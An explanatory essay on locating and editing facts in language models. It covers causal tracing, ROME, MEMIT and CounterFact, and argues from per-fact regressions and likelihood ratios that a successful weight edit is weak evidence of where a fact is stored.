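# Why successful weight edits are weak evidence about where a language model stores facts

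## How a language model's facts are traced and rewritten

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. Given "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", a reasonably good model ranks "Paris" first. The model acquired that fact through training, which adjusted millions or billions of numerical weights, none of them labeled. Since around 2020, researchers have tried to work out which weights matter for which facts, and to change single facts by altering weights directly. Changing facts this way is called model editing or knowledge editing.

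The best-known editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes one matrix in one layer so that the model completes the same sentence with "Rome". "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT", which introduced the method, presents that success as evidence of where the model had stored the fact. The strength of that evidence depends on exactly what the experiments measured and changed.

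### From a sentence to a prediction

Researchers who edit language models represent a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, is located in, Paris). To check whether a model has the fact, they put the subject and relation into a template sentence and see whether the model continues with the object.

Before the model computes anything, a tokenizer cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Eiffel Tower" takes up more than one, and "Tower" is the last of them. Each token becomes a vector (a list of numbers) called its embedding. From then on every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, and every layer of the network adds something to it. In symbols, the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$ is

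$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $a$ is the output of the layer's attention part and $m$ the output of its MLP part (short for multi-layer perceptron). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, describes the stream as a communication channel that all components share. They only ever add to it, so the vector at the top of the network is the embedding plus the sum of everything the layers contributed on the way up.

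Attention at a given position draws on that position and all earlier ones, while the MLP uses only its own position (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025). In the Eiffel Tower example, the model makes its prediction from the vector at the final word, "of", so anything it has computed at "Tower" can get there only through attention.

In an MLP layer, an up-projection matrix first expands the incoming vector, typically to four times its width. A nonlinear function then sets most negative entries to zero or close to it. Finally, a down-projection matrix brings the result back to the width of the residual stream. If $k$ is the nonlinear function's output and $W$ is the down-projection matrix, the layer's output is $m = Wk$.

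### A matrix as a memory

The idea that a multiplication like $Wk$ could be a memory lookup is fifty years old. Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, built a matrix out of pairs of vectors, each pair consisting of a key $q$ and the data $x$ that should come back when someone presents that key. The recipe is to multiply each data vector by its key, laid on its side, and add up the results: $M = \sum_p x_p q_p^T$. Multiplying $M$ by one of the keys then gives

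$$M q_r = x_r \|q_r\|^2 + \sum_{p \neq r} x_p \,(q_p^T q_r)$$

If the keys all have length one and are at right angles to each other, the second term is zero and the lookup returns exactly the right data vector. If some keys aren't at right angles, the lookup can also return some of the data stored under other keys, which is called crosstalk. For example, if the keys for the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre have length one and an inner product of 0.1, looking up the tower returns the tower's data plus a tenth of the Louvre's.

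*A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory* (Anderson, 1972) proposed the same arithmetic as a model of nerve cells, in which each connection between two groups of neurons changes in proportion to the product of the activity at its two ends. All the associations are added together in the same connections. *Representation of Associated Data by Matrix Operators* (Kohonen and Ruohonen, 1973) replaced this sum with a least-squares solution. The resulting matrix recalls every item perfectly if the keys are linearly independent (no key is a weighted sum of the others), and otherwise minimizes the squared error.

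Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) made the link to language models in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Feed-forward layers, another name for MLP layers, hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters. Geva and colleagues treated each neuron in the wide middle vector as a memory cell, in which the incoming weights are a key that matches certain inputs and the outgoing weights are a value that the layer adds to the stream when the key matches. They sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and asked graduate students to look for patterns in the 25 text snippets that activated each neuron most. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. One neuron responded to text about television shows, and another to military text ending in "base" or "bases".

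The values were harder to read. In the upper layers, the word ranked highest by a neuron's value matched the actual next word of the neuron's top snippet in up to 3.5% of cases, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. In the lower layers, the match rate was close to zero. Single neurons also usually did not determine a layer's top word. A typical input activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least about 68% of cases the word ranked highest by the layer's combined output was not ranked highest by any single neuron.

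ROME comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*, who kept the vocabulary and changed what it refers to. Their key is the whole wide vector $k$ entering the down-projection, and their value is the whole vector $Wk$ leaving it, so that $W$ is a linear memory of Kohonen's kind. "Key" and "value" have this meaning from here on. (Attention has keys and values too, and they are unrelated.)

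### Causal tracing

A model has dozens of MLP layers, and ROME edits one. To choose that layer, Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing, which takes three runs of the model. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching, which means taking an internal state from one run and inserting it into another.

1. **Clean run.** The model processes "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" as usual. The researcher records every internal vector and the probability of "Paris".
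2. **Corrupted run.** The researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject tokens, so that the model can no longer tell which building the sentence is about. The probability of "Paris" drops.
3. **Restored run.** The noise stays, but at one chosen position and layer the researcher puts back the vector from the clean run and lets the model compute onward from there. If "Paris" recovers, that vector carried information that matters for the answer.

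Repeating the third run for every position and layer gives a map of the network. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, write the quantity on the map as

$$\text{tracing effect} = p(o_{true} \mid s_{noise}, r, h_t^{(l)}) - p(o_{true} \mid s_{noise}, r)$$

that is, the probability of the true object with the clean vector restored at position $t$ and layer $l$, minus its probability with the noise alone. They also use a fractional version, which divides this by the total drop between the clean and corrupted runs. Zero then means that restoring the vector did nothing and one means that it brought back the full original probability.

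Meng and colleagues ran the procedure on 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL gets right. The model has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The correct object had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% under noise. Restoring the single most effective vector at the last subject token raised the average to 19.5%, recovering about three fifths of the loss. The most effective layer varies from fact to fact, so restoring the same layer for every fact gives lower averages, with a peak of 15.0% around layer 15.

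The map had two bright regions. One was at the end of the prompt in the upper layers, as expected, because restoring the last vector before the output restores the output by construction. The other, a new finding, was in the early and middle layers at the last subject token ("Tower" in the example).

To find out what produces the early region, Meng and colleagues restored MLP and attention outputs separately. Restoring a single MLP output had a negligible effect, so they restored runs of ten neighbouring layers at a time. For MLPs, the effect was largest at the last subject token, in a window centred on layer 17. For attention, it was largest at the last word of the prompt, around layer 32. They also restored a vector at the last subject token while freezing the MLPs at that position in their corrupted state. This removed much of the effect of restoring vectors from low layers but not from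 high layers, which suggests that the answer depends on what the MLPs in between compute. In one exception to the pattern, when the model places the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric in Tokyo, the decisive token is "Mitsubishi" and the last subject token hardly matters.

Meng and colleagues inferred from this that middle-layer MLPs at "Tower" take in a representation of the subject and add properties of the Eiffel Tower to the residual stream, and that attention in later layers copies what the answer needs to the end of the sentence. *But is it really in Rome?*, a walkthrough of ROME on the forum LessWrong, points out that the model processes "Tower" before it reaches "is located in", so the MLPs there can't be responding to a question about location. They have to supply many properties, from which later attention selects.

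Later work has repeated the tracing on newer models, with mostly similar results. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same early MLP site and late attention site in all four models it covers, two of which do not generate text from left to right. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) finds the early MLP site in GPT-2 XL and Llama-family models, but in Qwen-based models it finds that the effect concentrates in early attention layers.

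### Rewriting the fact with ROME

The first step in the edit is to choose a layer. For GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues used layer 18 for every fact, which is near the centre of the MLP effect on the averaged map. The remaining steps are to find the key that represents the Eiffel Tower in that layer, find a value that would lead the model to output "Rome", and change $W$ so that the key returns that value.

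The researcher finds the key $k_*$ by running the model on text that ends in "Eiffel Tower" and recording the wide vector inside the MLP at the token "Tower". That vector depends slightly on the preceding text, so ROME averages it over twenty random openings of five or ten tokens each.

To find the value $v_*$, the researcher keeps the weights fixed and treats the MLP's output at "Tower" as a free vector. Gradient descent (repeated small steps in whichever direction lowers an error) adjusts this vector to make "Rome" likely after "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". A second term in the error penalises any change in how the model continues "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still treats the Eiffel Tower as a tower. The search runs for at most 20 steps and tunes $v_*$ against the output of the full network, including all the layers above the one being edited.

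Now the matrix has to change so that $k_*$ returns $v_*$. Many matrices would do that, and ROME picks the one that disturbs the layer's other outputs least. Let the columns of $K$ be the keys already in use and the columns of $V$ their values. The task is to minimise $\|W'K - V\|^2$ subject to $W'k_* = v_*$. If the old matrix was the least-squares solution for the old pairs, it satisfies $WKK^T = VK^T$. The constrained solution satisfies $W'KK^T = VK^T + \Lambda k_*^T$, where $\Lambda$ is a column vector still to be found. Subtract the first equation from the second, write $C$ for $KK^T$, and the result is

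$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

Substituting the new matrix $W'$ into the condition $W'k_* = v_*$ gives the expression for $\Lambda$. As a check, multiplying $W'$ by $k_*$ cancels the denominator and leaves $Wk_* + (v_* - Wk_*) = v_*$. The change to the matrix is called "rank-one" because it is one column vector times one row vector. $V$ no longer appears in the formula, which gives an answer whatever $W$ held before.

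$C$ describes how the layer's keys are usually distributed. It is their uncentred covariance, meaning the average of $kk^T$ up to a constant factor that cancels in the update. Nobody has a full list of the keys a model uses, so Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from 100,000 key vectors collected while the model processed Wikipedia articles, at all tokens and not just at the names of things. Including $C$ limits how much the edit changes the outputs for other keys. After the edit, the output for another key $k$ shifts by $\Lambda$ times $k_*^T C^{-1} k$. The inverse gives less weight to directions in which keys vary a lot and more to what is unusual about the Eiffel Tower's key, so this number should be small for most other inputs. If $C$ were the identity matrix and $k_*$ had length one, the update would reduce to $(v_* - Wk_*)k_*^T$, which is Kohonen's 1972 rule applied to the difference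 between the new value and the old one.

The edit takes about two seconds on a single graphics processor, and its effects can reach well beyond the sentence used to make it. Meng and colleagues edited GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and then asked it how to get to the tower from Berlin. The model described a train journey ending in Rome, and it also placed the tower across from the Vatican. But the edit depends on the key, which appears only where the subject's name does. *But is it really in Rome?* found that prompts that start from the location, without naming the Eiffel Tower, get the same answers as before the edit.

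### Scoring an edit

It is easy to make a model output "Rome" as the location of the Eiffel Tower, but a crude edit might also make it output "Rome" for every landmark in Paris, or work only for one exact wording. Meng and colleagues built a dataset called CounterFact to detect both failures. Each of its 21,919 records pairs a true triple with a false object that the edited model should output instead. The false objects generally start out less probable than the true ones, so the edit has to reverse that order. Each record also contains paraphrases of the prompt and about ten "neighbourhood" prompts about other subjects that share the true object. For the Eiffel Tower, one of these could be a sentence about where the Louvre is.

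Three scores follow from this, and Hase and colleagues scale each to run from 0 to 1 in ordinary cases. The **rewrite score** is the rise in the new object's probability as a fraction of the largest rise possible:

$$\frac{p_{after}(o_{false} \mid s, r) - p_{before}(o_{false} \mid s, r)}{1 - p_{before}(o_{false} \mid s, r)}$$

If "Rome" goes from 0.02 to 0.98, the score is 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98. The **paraphrase score** is the same calculation on reworded prompts, averaged over the available rewordings. The **neighbourhood score** looks at a neighbouring subject $s^*$ and rewards the edit for leaving it alone:

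$$1 - \frac{|p_{after}(o_{false} \mid s^*, r) - p_{before}(o_{false} \mid s^*, r)|}{0.5 + |p_{before}(o_{false} \mid s^*, r) - 0.5|}$$

The denominator is the most the probability could have risen. If the edit raises the probability of "Rome" as the Louvre's location from 0.02 to 0.51, the increase is 0.49 out of a possible 0.98, so the score is 0.5.

In their own tests, Meng and colleagues used a simpler count of how often the model gave the new object a higher probability than the old one or, for neighbours, how often the old one remained more probable. ROME stood out because its edits carried over to paraphrases with little effect on neighbours. On 7,500 CounterFact records with GPT-2 XL, it succeeded on the edited prompt in 100.0% of cases (after rounding) and on paraphrases in 96.4%. Neighbours kept the right answer in 75.4% of cases, against 78.1% before any edit. Fine-tuning a single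 layer, which means continuing to train it on the new statement, also reached 100.0% on the edited prompt, but neighbours fell to 40.4%.

### Many edits at once

ROME edits one fact at a time, and applying it repeatedly damages the model. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced a successor, MEMIT, that inserts thousands of facts together and spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J these are layers 3 to 8, again chosen by causal tracing. For each fact, MEMIT first finds the residual-stream vector that the last subject token should have at layer 8. It then works upward from layer 3, editing each layer to close part of the remaining gap between the current vector and this target. Layer 3 closes a sixth of the gap, layer 4 closes a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 closes the rest.

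Within a layer the algebra is close to ROME's. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) puts the difference, ROME insists that the new key return the new value exactly, while MEMIT adds the new pairs to the least-squares problem and accepts a compromise with the old ones. The update is

$$\Delta = R K_1^T (C_0 + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}$$

with the new keys as the columns of $K_1$, the gaps between desired and current outputs as the columns of $R$, and $C_0$ as a scaled version of ROME's $C$. For a single fact in a single layer this is ROME's formula with $C_0$ in place of $C$ and a 1 added to the denominator. The compromise pays off at scale. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J on a question-answering dataset called zsRE, the model gave the requested answer 96.7% of the time with MEMIT and 21.0% of the time with ROME applied fact by fact. Both methods remain in wide use, which is the reason *One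 Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) gives for still studying what they do to a model.

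## The argument from a successful edit to a storage place

A ROME edit can make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by changing only one matrix in one layer. This is weak evidence that the model stored the tower's location in that layer, but people still draw that conclusion. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026), a paper on editing a small model's weights, credits ROME with showing that the MLPs of middle layers store factual knowledge. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026), which re-tests a later method of the same family, describes the idea behind the family as finding the layer and the key–value pair that encode a fact, then overwriting the value.

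Written out as an argument, the inference goes like this:

1. The researcher changed only the weights of layer $L$.
2. The model now states the new fact, in paraphrases as well as in the edited sentence, while similar facts stay as they were.
3. This outcome is much more likely if the changed weights held the old fact than if they did not.
4. So layer $L$ held the old fact, and held it as a key–value pair.

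ROME makes premise 1 true by construction, and datasets like CounterFact test premise 2. Premise 3 usually goes unstated, but the argument fails without it.

The last line contains two conclusions, one about place and one about format, and either could be true without the other. If a model kept all its facts as key–value pairs but spread each one over ten layers, the conclusion about format would be right and the one about layer $L$ wrong. Layer $L$ could also be the only source of "Paris" without having a separate entry for the Eiffel Tower, if it computed the answer from features that many French landmarks share.

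### The evidence from ROME

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) are more careful than most summaries of their work. Based on causal tracing, they hypothesize that the middle-layer MLPs store facts, and they use editing to test this. They try to replace an old triple with a new one so that the change carries over to paraphrases without affecting other subjects. If this works, they take it as a sign that they understand how the model stores associations.

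Paraphrases and neighbours matter here because they help distinguish knowing from saying. On a project page with the same title as the paper, Meng, Bau and colleagues point out that one can train a model to parrot a sentence without changing what it knows. They argue that knowledge has two hallmarks: it survives a change of wording, and changing one piece of it leaves other pieces unchanged.

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, supports this argument with the philosopher Martin Davies's notion of a "causal common factor", a single internal mechanism through which a system produces all its answers about the same fact. Altering such a mechanism should change every answer that depends on it and no others. ROME edits come fairly close to that pattern, which Budding takes as preliminary evidence that the edited MLP is a causal common factor. If the network had memorised each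 sentence separately, an edit to one sentence would leave its paraphrases unchanged.

ROME, the editing method of Meng and colleagues, does change a model's answers. On 2,000 CounterFact records with GPT-J, it made the new answer more probable than the old one in 99.9% of edited prompts and 99.1% of paraphrases. On prompts about neighbouring subjects, the model favoured the right answer in 78.9% of cases, down from 83.0% before editing. The edits also affect longer texts. After an edit that made Pierre Curie's field medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, but it still described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer, as it had before the edit. Fifteen volunteers compared texts for 50 inserted facts. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact than text from a model fine-tuned under a tight limit on weight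 changes, although they found ROME's text somewhat less fluent.

None of this singles out a layer, but Meng and colleagues also compared layers by running ROME on GPT-2 XL at every combination of layer and token position, taking the key from the token at that position. Edits worked best at the last subject token, where generalisation and specificity both peaked in the middle layers. Generalisation was highest at layer 18, next to the centre of the MLP effect in causal tracing. Keys from earlier or later tokens gave edits that generalised poorly, affected other subjects, or both.

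Meng and colleagues also fine-tuned the attention weights of layer 33, near the peak of the attention effect in causal tracing, to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The resulting model reproduced the new sentence, but when asked what the Eiffel Tower was, it output text describing the tower as a symbol of France. The ROME-edited model's output described it as the symbol of Rome. Meng and colleagues concluded from the layer results that they had an understanding "not only of *where* factual associations are stored, but also *how*".

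The comparison across layers is the strongest part of this argument, because an edit that worked equally well at every layer would not be evidence for any particular storage place. But the comparison uses averages. Hase and colleagues object that tracing effects and editing success can both peak in the middle layers on average even if the two are unrelated for individual facts.

The peak can also be explained without storage. In the first few layers, the vector at "Tower" may not yet combine the words of the name, so a key taken from there could also fit other towers. By the late layers, attention has already carried the needed information from "Tower" to the end of the prompt, so a change at "Tower" comes too late. An edit should work best in between, after the model has identified the subject and before attention has passed the result on, regardless of where "Paris" came from. This is a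 conjecture, but it fits the tracing results as well as the storage hypothesis does.

The contrast with attention is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two edits differ in method as well as place. ROME solves for a new matrix, while the attention edit used fine-tuning that could change each weight by at most 0.001. The method affects which layer looks best. When Meng and colleagues searched for the best layer at which to fine-tune an MLP, they chose layer 1 for GPT-2 XL and layer 21 for GPT-J.

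### Whether the model has the new fact

Premise 2 is open to doubt. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine recent editing methods with two newer models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In one example, the edit changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited models completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", as intended, but they also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English".

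All nine methods failed on negated prompts in all four datasets. Liu and colleagues also edited the models with the negated statement, that Darrieux's mother tongue is not English. The models still tended to answer "English", with or without "not" in the question. The methods also did much worse when the models had to say whether the new statement was true or false instead of producing the target word. Liu and colleagues suspect that the edits tie the name "Darrieux" to the word "English", largely regardless of the words in between. Standard tests contain no prompts about the edited subject for which the new answer would be wrong, so this kind of shortcut gets a perfect score.

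Models can mishandle "not" even without editing, which may explain part of the negation result. The true-or-false result is harder to explain away. On the other hand, an edit that only linked a name to a word would not obviously lead a model to credit Pierre Curie with a vaccine. Edits seem to install something broader than a memorised sentence but narrower than a fact. Premise 2 of the storage argument can stand if "states the new fact" means only what CounterFact measures.

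### What "stored at layer L" can mean

Storing a fact at a layer can mean that the fact is readable there, that the model can use it there, or that a researcher can change it there. These properties are called representational, causal and editable localisation, respectively, and each requires its own kind of evidence.

A researcher could show that the Eiffel Tower's location is readable at layer 18 by training a simple classifier to predict a landmark's city from the layer's activations and testing it on landmarks it has not seen. To show that layer 18 is special, the classifier must also do better there than on an equally large part of the network elsewhere. Even that would not show that the model uses the information. It also would not show that layer 18's weights supplied the information, since the residual stream carries forward what earlier layers added.

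To test whether a model uses a component to produce an answer, researchers intervene in the model's computation and check whether the answer changes as predicted. They can restore the component in a damaged run, which shows whether it is enough to bring the answer back, or remove it from an intact run, which shows whether the model needs it. These tests can disagree, for example when a model has two copies of a fact in different layers. Restoring either copy may bring back the answer, while removing either one changes nothing because the model can still use the other. A claim that a model uses a component therefore has to specify the intervention. Causal tracing mostly uses restoration.

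ROME measures whether a fact can be changed. The evidence is an update to one region of the weights that produces the new answer, including for paraphrased prompts, and leaves other facts unchanged. To claim that layer 18 is the best place to change the fact, a researcher has to try the same method elsewhere in the model, with the same limit on the size of the change, and get worse results.

The usual meaning of "a layer stores a fact" is closest to use, but it also requires the information to be in the layer's own weights and not just in the vectors that reach it. A successful edit shows changeability. The argument relies on premise 3 to infer storage from changeability, and that premise needs its own support.

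Researchers often infer where a fact is stored from a successful edit. Hase and colleagues cite more than a dozen studies that locate some behaviour in a network and then check the location by editing it. They consider this step reasonable, but note that it leaves open whether edits work better where the evidence for a location is stronger, whether the change requires editing that location, and whether editing another would have worked better. In their view, causal tracing shows where the model's representations carry information about the fact, while editing shows where one can intervene to change the answer.

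### A filter that passes the test

Suppose a short program sits between the model and the user. It passes the model's answers on unchanged unless the question and answer match an entry in an initially empty table of exceptions. A researcher adds one entry, which makes the program print "Rome" when the question is about the Eiffel Tower and the answer is "Paris".

The researcher changed only the filter, so premise 1 holds. Premise 2 also holds, because paraphrased questions get the answer "Rome" and the Louvre stays in Paris. But premise 3 fails, because the filter held no facts before the edit and the model behind it still produces "Paris" every time. The edit would have worked wherever the system stored the old fact.

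After the edit, the filter contains something very like a key–value pair. The researcher put it there in that form, so its presence is not evidence of how or where the model stored the old fact. The same is true of ROME. On their project page, Meng and colleagues describe individual memories as rank-one slices of the weights, and write "Experiments confirm this view" on the grounds that rank-one updates change facts specifically and generally. The experiments establish that one can add an association in this form, but not that training had already put associations there in the same form.

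A filter that swaps words could not describe a train journey from Berlin to Rome, as a model edited with ROME can, so ROME does more than replace the last word. But a program that held no facts before the edit could also produce this kind of generalisation. Suppose it sits in front of the model and adds "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" to every prompt that mentions the tower. A capable model would then give directions to Rome and suggest sights nearby. Such systems exist. Liu and colleagues describe one group of methods that look up new facts in an external knowledge base, and another that puts them in additional parameters or networks. Rich generalisation is a sign that the new information enters early enough for the rest of the model to use it, but the old information may have entered somewhere else.

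### Inserting, overriding, erasing and replacing

"Editing a fact" can refer to at least four operations. Inserting adds an association, whether or not the model already had one. Overriding leaves the old association in place but outweighs it with a new signal. Erasing removes the old association without supplying a new answer. Replacing removes the old association and puts a new one in the same place. Only replacing fits the picture of a storage slot with new contents, but testing whether "Rome" is now more probable than "Paris" doesn't distinguish replacing from overriding.

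ROME's formula does not show whether an edit has replaced a fact or overridden it. After the update, layer $L$ responds to the Eiffel Tower's key with $v_*$ instead of its old output $Wk_*$. If $Wk_*$ was the model's only source for "Paris", the edit has replaced the fact, but if other layers also supply "Paris", the edit has overridden them. Telling these cases apart requires knowing where the model stored the fact, which is what the edit was supposed to reveal. The search for $v_*$ also rewards any vector that makes the model answer "Rome", without separately requiring that the vector contain no information about Paris.

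Hase and colleagues think overriding is the more likely explanation. They suggest that a single edited layer can outweigh the contributions of five or ten others, whether those come before or after it. They sum up the hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." *One Mask to Rule Them All* raises the related possibility that ROME and MEMIT succeed by capturing the model's attention, without changing the stored association.

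Even if a fact can only be deleted where it is stored, an edit that counts as erasing it may leave it intact, because erasure is measured by the model's output. Hase and colleagues treat erasing a fact as a separate problem from injecting an error. For the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", injecting an error means raising the probability of "Sweden", and erasing the fact means lowering the probability of "Spain". An edit can lower that probability by adding a signal that suppresses the word, just as a filter could delete it from the output.

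### How much a successful edit counts

Premise 3 compares two probabilities, and their ratio measures how strongly a successful edit supports storage at layer $L$:

$$\frac{P(\text{edit works} \mid \text{stored at } L)}{P(\text{edit works} \mid \text{not stored at } L)}$$

By Bayes' rule, a successful edit should multiply a reader's prior odds that layer $L$ stored the fact by this ratio. If edits worked 99% of the time at layers that hold the fact and 33% of the time at layers that don't, the ratio would be 3, and a reader who started at even odds should end up 75% confident. If edits worked 99% of the time in both cases, the ratio would be 1 and the odds should not change. The same is true of the output filter, for which both probabilities are 1. A success rate near 100% is therefore not strong evidence by itself.

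The ratio also depends on the editing method, as failed edits show most clearly. Meng and colleagues compared ROME with other methods, including one that edits "knowledge neurons", MLP neurons that an attribution method assigns to a particular fact. Rewriting these neurons' weights in GPT-2 XL made the new answer more probable than the old one in 28.7% of cases, only slightly more than the 22.2% in the unedited model. If a successful edit is evidence that the edited weights held the fact, a failed edit should be evidence that they did not, but it could also mean that the method rewrites neurons poorly. A failed edit is weaker evidence against a location when the method often fails even on weights that do hold the fact.

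The probability that an edit at layer $L$ succeeds when the fact is not stored there is hard to estimate. The fact could be in a different layer, spread thinly over many layers or dependent on attention weights, and the edit may have a different chance of working in each case. Estimating the probability requires editing layers where there is some independent reason to think the fact is absent. Hase and colleagues used causal tracing for this and found that ROME works at most layers anyway.

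Meng and colleagues conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well, citing a finding by Zhao and colleagues (2021) that exchanging a transformer's layers has little effect on its behaviour. Their editing experiment therefore tests whether a middle layer can be modified to store an arbitrary fact. But if the conjecture is right, an edit at layer 18 should work just as well when the model originally stored the fact at layer 14, so a successful edit at layer 18 doesn't show which of the two layers held it. Success could still be evidence for storage in the middle MLPs as a group over, say, late attention. Hase and colleagues doubt that layers are so interchangeable, because swapping them arbitrarily does great damage to a model. The experiment that Meng and colleagues cite swapped adjacent layers, so both observations may well be correct, with layers interchangeable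 only over short distances.

For the claim about format, the ratio is the probability that the edit works if $W$ is a key–value memory, divided by the probability that it works if $W$ is not. The denominator looks high because ROME's formula makes the matrix return $v_*$ for the key $k_*$ whatever the matrix held before.

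## Edits that succeed where causal tracing finds little

For individual facts, causal tracing often finds the largest effect outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit. In GPT-J, they edit within layers 4 to 9 of 28, counting from 1 (the MEMIT paper counts from 0). When Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in this model, many had their largest effect at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If ROME works by overwriting the stored fact, an edit at layer 6 should work better on facts with a large tracing effect at that layer than on facts with a small one.

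### Comparing fact by fact

Hase and colleagues compared tracing and editing fact by fact rather than comparing averages. They took about a tenth of CounterFact and kept the 652 facts, about a third of those taken, for which GPT-J produced the true object within 36 tokens of the prompt. For each fact, they ran ROME separately at nine layers (1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28). They also traced each fact, restoring the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time. They measured a layer's tracing effect as the largest effect at any token position, expressed as a fraction of the probability lost to the noise.

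ROME worked at nearly every layer tested, with a mean rewrite score of 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at all the others except the last. Since no score can exceed 100%, a mean of 96% implies that at most 8% of the facts scored below 50%.

Larger tracing effects did not predict more successful edits. At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, so facts with larger tracing effects were, if anything, slightly harder to rewrite. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

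Hase and colleagues then pooled the layers and fitted linear regressions to predict the rewrite score. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in the scores ($R^2$ = 0.947), and the tracing effect alone accounted for 1.6%. Together they accounted for 94.8%, so tracing added about 0.1 percentage points.

Layer 28 probably accounts for most of the 0.947 figure for the choice of layer. It is the last layer, so no later attention can carry a change at "Tower" to the end of the prompt, and an edit there can hardly affect the next word. The published prediction errors fit this explanation, since they imply a total variance of about 0.10, roughly what eight layers with scores near 1 and one layer with scores near 0 would produce. Among the other eight layers, the choice makes little difference to the rewrite score. The relevant comparison for the storage claim is within each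 layer, where tracing has almost no relation to edit success.

### A worked example of the update

These results give rough numbers for the likelihood ratio. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that layer 6 holds a certain fact, and then learns that an edit at layer 6 succeeded. Take 0.99 as the chance of success if the layer holds the fact and 0.96 as the chance if it does not. The ratio is about 1.03, and the update is

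$$\frac{0.20}{0.80} \times \frac{0.99}{0.96} \approx 0.258, \qquad \frac{0.258}{1 + 0.258} \approx 0.205$$

The reader's confidence rises from 20% to about 20.5%. For it to reach 50%, edits would have to succeed four times as often at layers with the fact as at layers without it, so they could succeed at most a quarter of the time at layers without it.

The two inputs, 99% and 96%, only approximate the true conditional probabilities, partly because a mean rewrite score is not a success rate. The 99% also covers all 652 facts, including those with little tracing effect at layer 6, and the 96% covers some facts that the edited layer may well store. If storage does matter to editing, this mixing makes the two numbers closer than the true probabilities are. However, Hase and colleagues tuned their editing methods at layer 6, so part of the small difference may have nothing to do with storage.

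A better estimate would keep the layer fixed and compare facts stored there with facts stored elsewhere. The within-layer correlations come closest to this. If tracing finds where facts are stored, these correlations suggest a ratio of about 1.

### Editing tasks that resemble tracing

Perhaps tracing predicts a different kind of edit. Causal tracing restores "Paris" in a run with a noisy subject, whereas the standard editing task is to make the model answer "Rome" to a clean prompt. Hase and colleagues called the standard task Error Injection and designed four variants. They tried each task with ROME, with MEMIT spread over five layers, and with fine-tuning of one or five layers under a cap on how much each weight could change. The table gives $R^2$ for the choice of layer alone, then for layer and tracing effect together.

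| Task | Goal of the edit | ROME | Fine-tuning, five layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Raise the probability of a false object | 0.947 → 0.948 | 0.775 → 0.777 |
| Tracing Reversal | Raise the probability of the answer the model gave under noise | 0.294 → 0.310 | 0.751 → 0.752 |
| Fact Erasure | Lower the probability of the true object | 0.857 → 0.858 | 0.698 → 0.700 |
| Fact Amplification | Raise the probability of the true object | 0.880 → 0.880 | 0.424 → 0.436 |
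| Fact Forcing | Raise the probability of the true object when the subject is noisy | 0.422 → 0.425 | 0.634 → 0.666 |

Across all twenty combinations of task and method, adding the tracing effect raised $R^2$ by at most 0.032. For Fact Erasure with ROME, the gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The Fact Erasure result is perhaps the hardest to reconcile with the storage claim, because removing a fact is the task one would most expect to need the right location.

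The largest gains came from Fact Forcing, which is the closest to tracing because it uses the same kind of noisy input and also aims to recover the true answer. Under fine-tuning, the tracing effect alone explained about 10% of the variance in success. It explained only about 3% once the regression included the layer, since some layers have both larger tracing effects and better edits on average. Hase and colleagues attribute the link between tracing and edit success to the noisy input, because changing only the target or the direction of the edit made little difference. They suspect there are deeper reasons why the link is weak but do not identify them.

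One likely reason is that tracing restores only the exact vector the layer produced in the clean run, while an editor can search for any vector that works. In Fact Forcing, the optimiser can make the layer produce a much stronger or quite different vector. A layer that contributed nothing to the original answer may still influence later layers enough to force that answer, so an edit there can succeed even if tracing finds little effect.

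### Scores near the ceiling

A defender of the storage claim could object that the near-zero correlations were almost inevitable, because if nearly every edit scores between 0.96 and 1, there is very little variation for tracing to explain. This objection is largely right for ROME's rewrite score, which a regression on layer alone predicts with a typical error of about 0.07.

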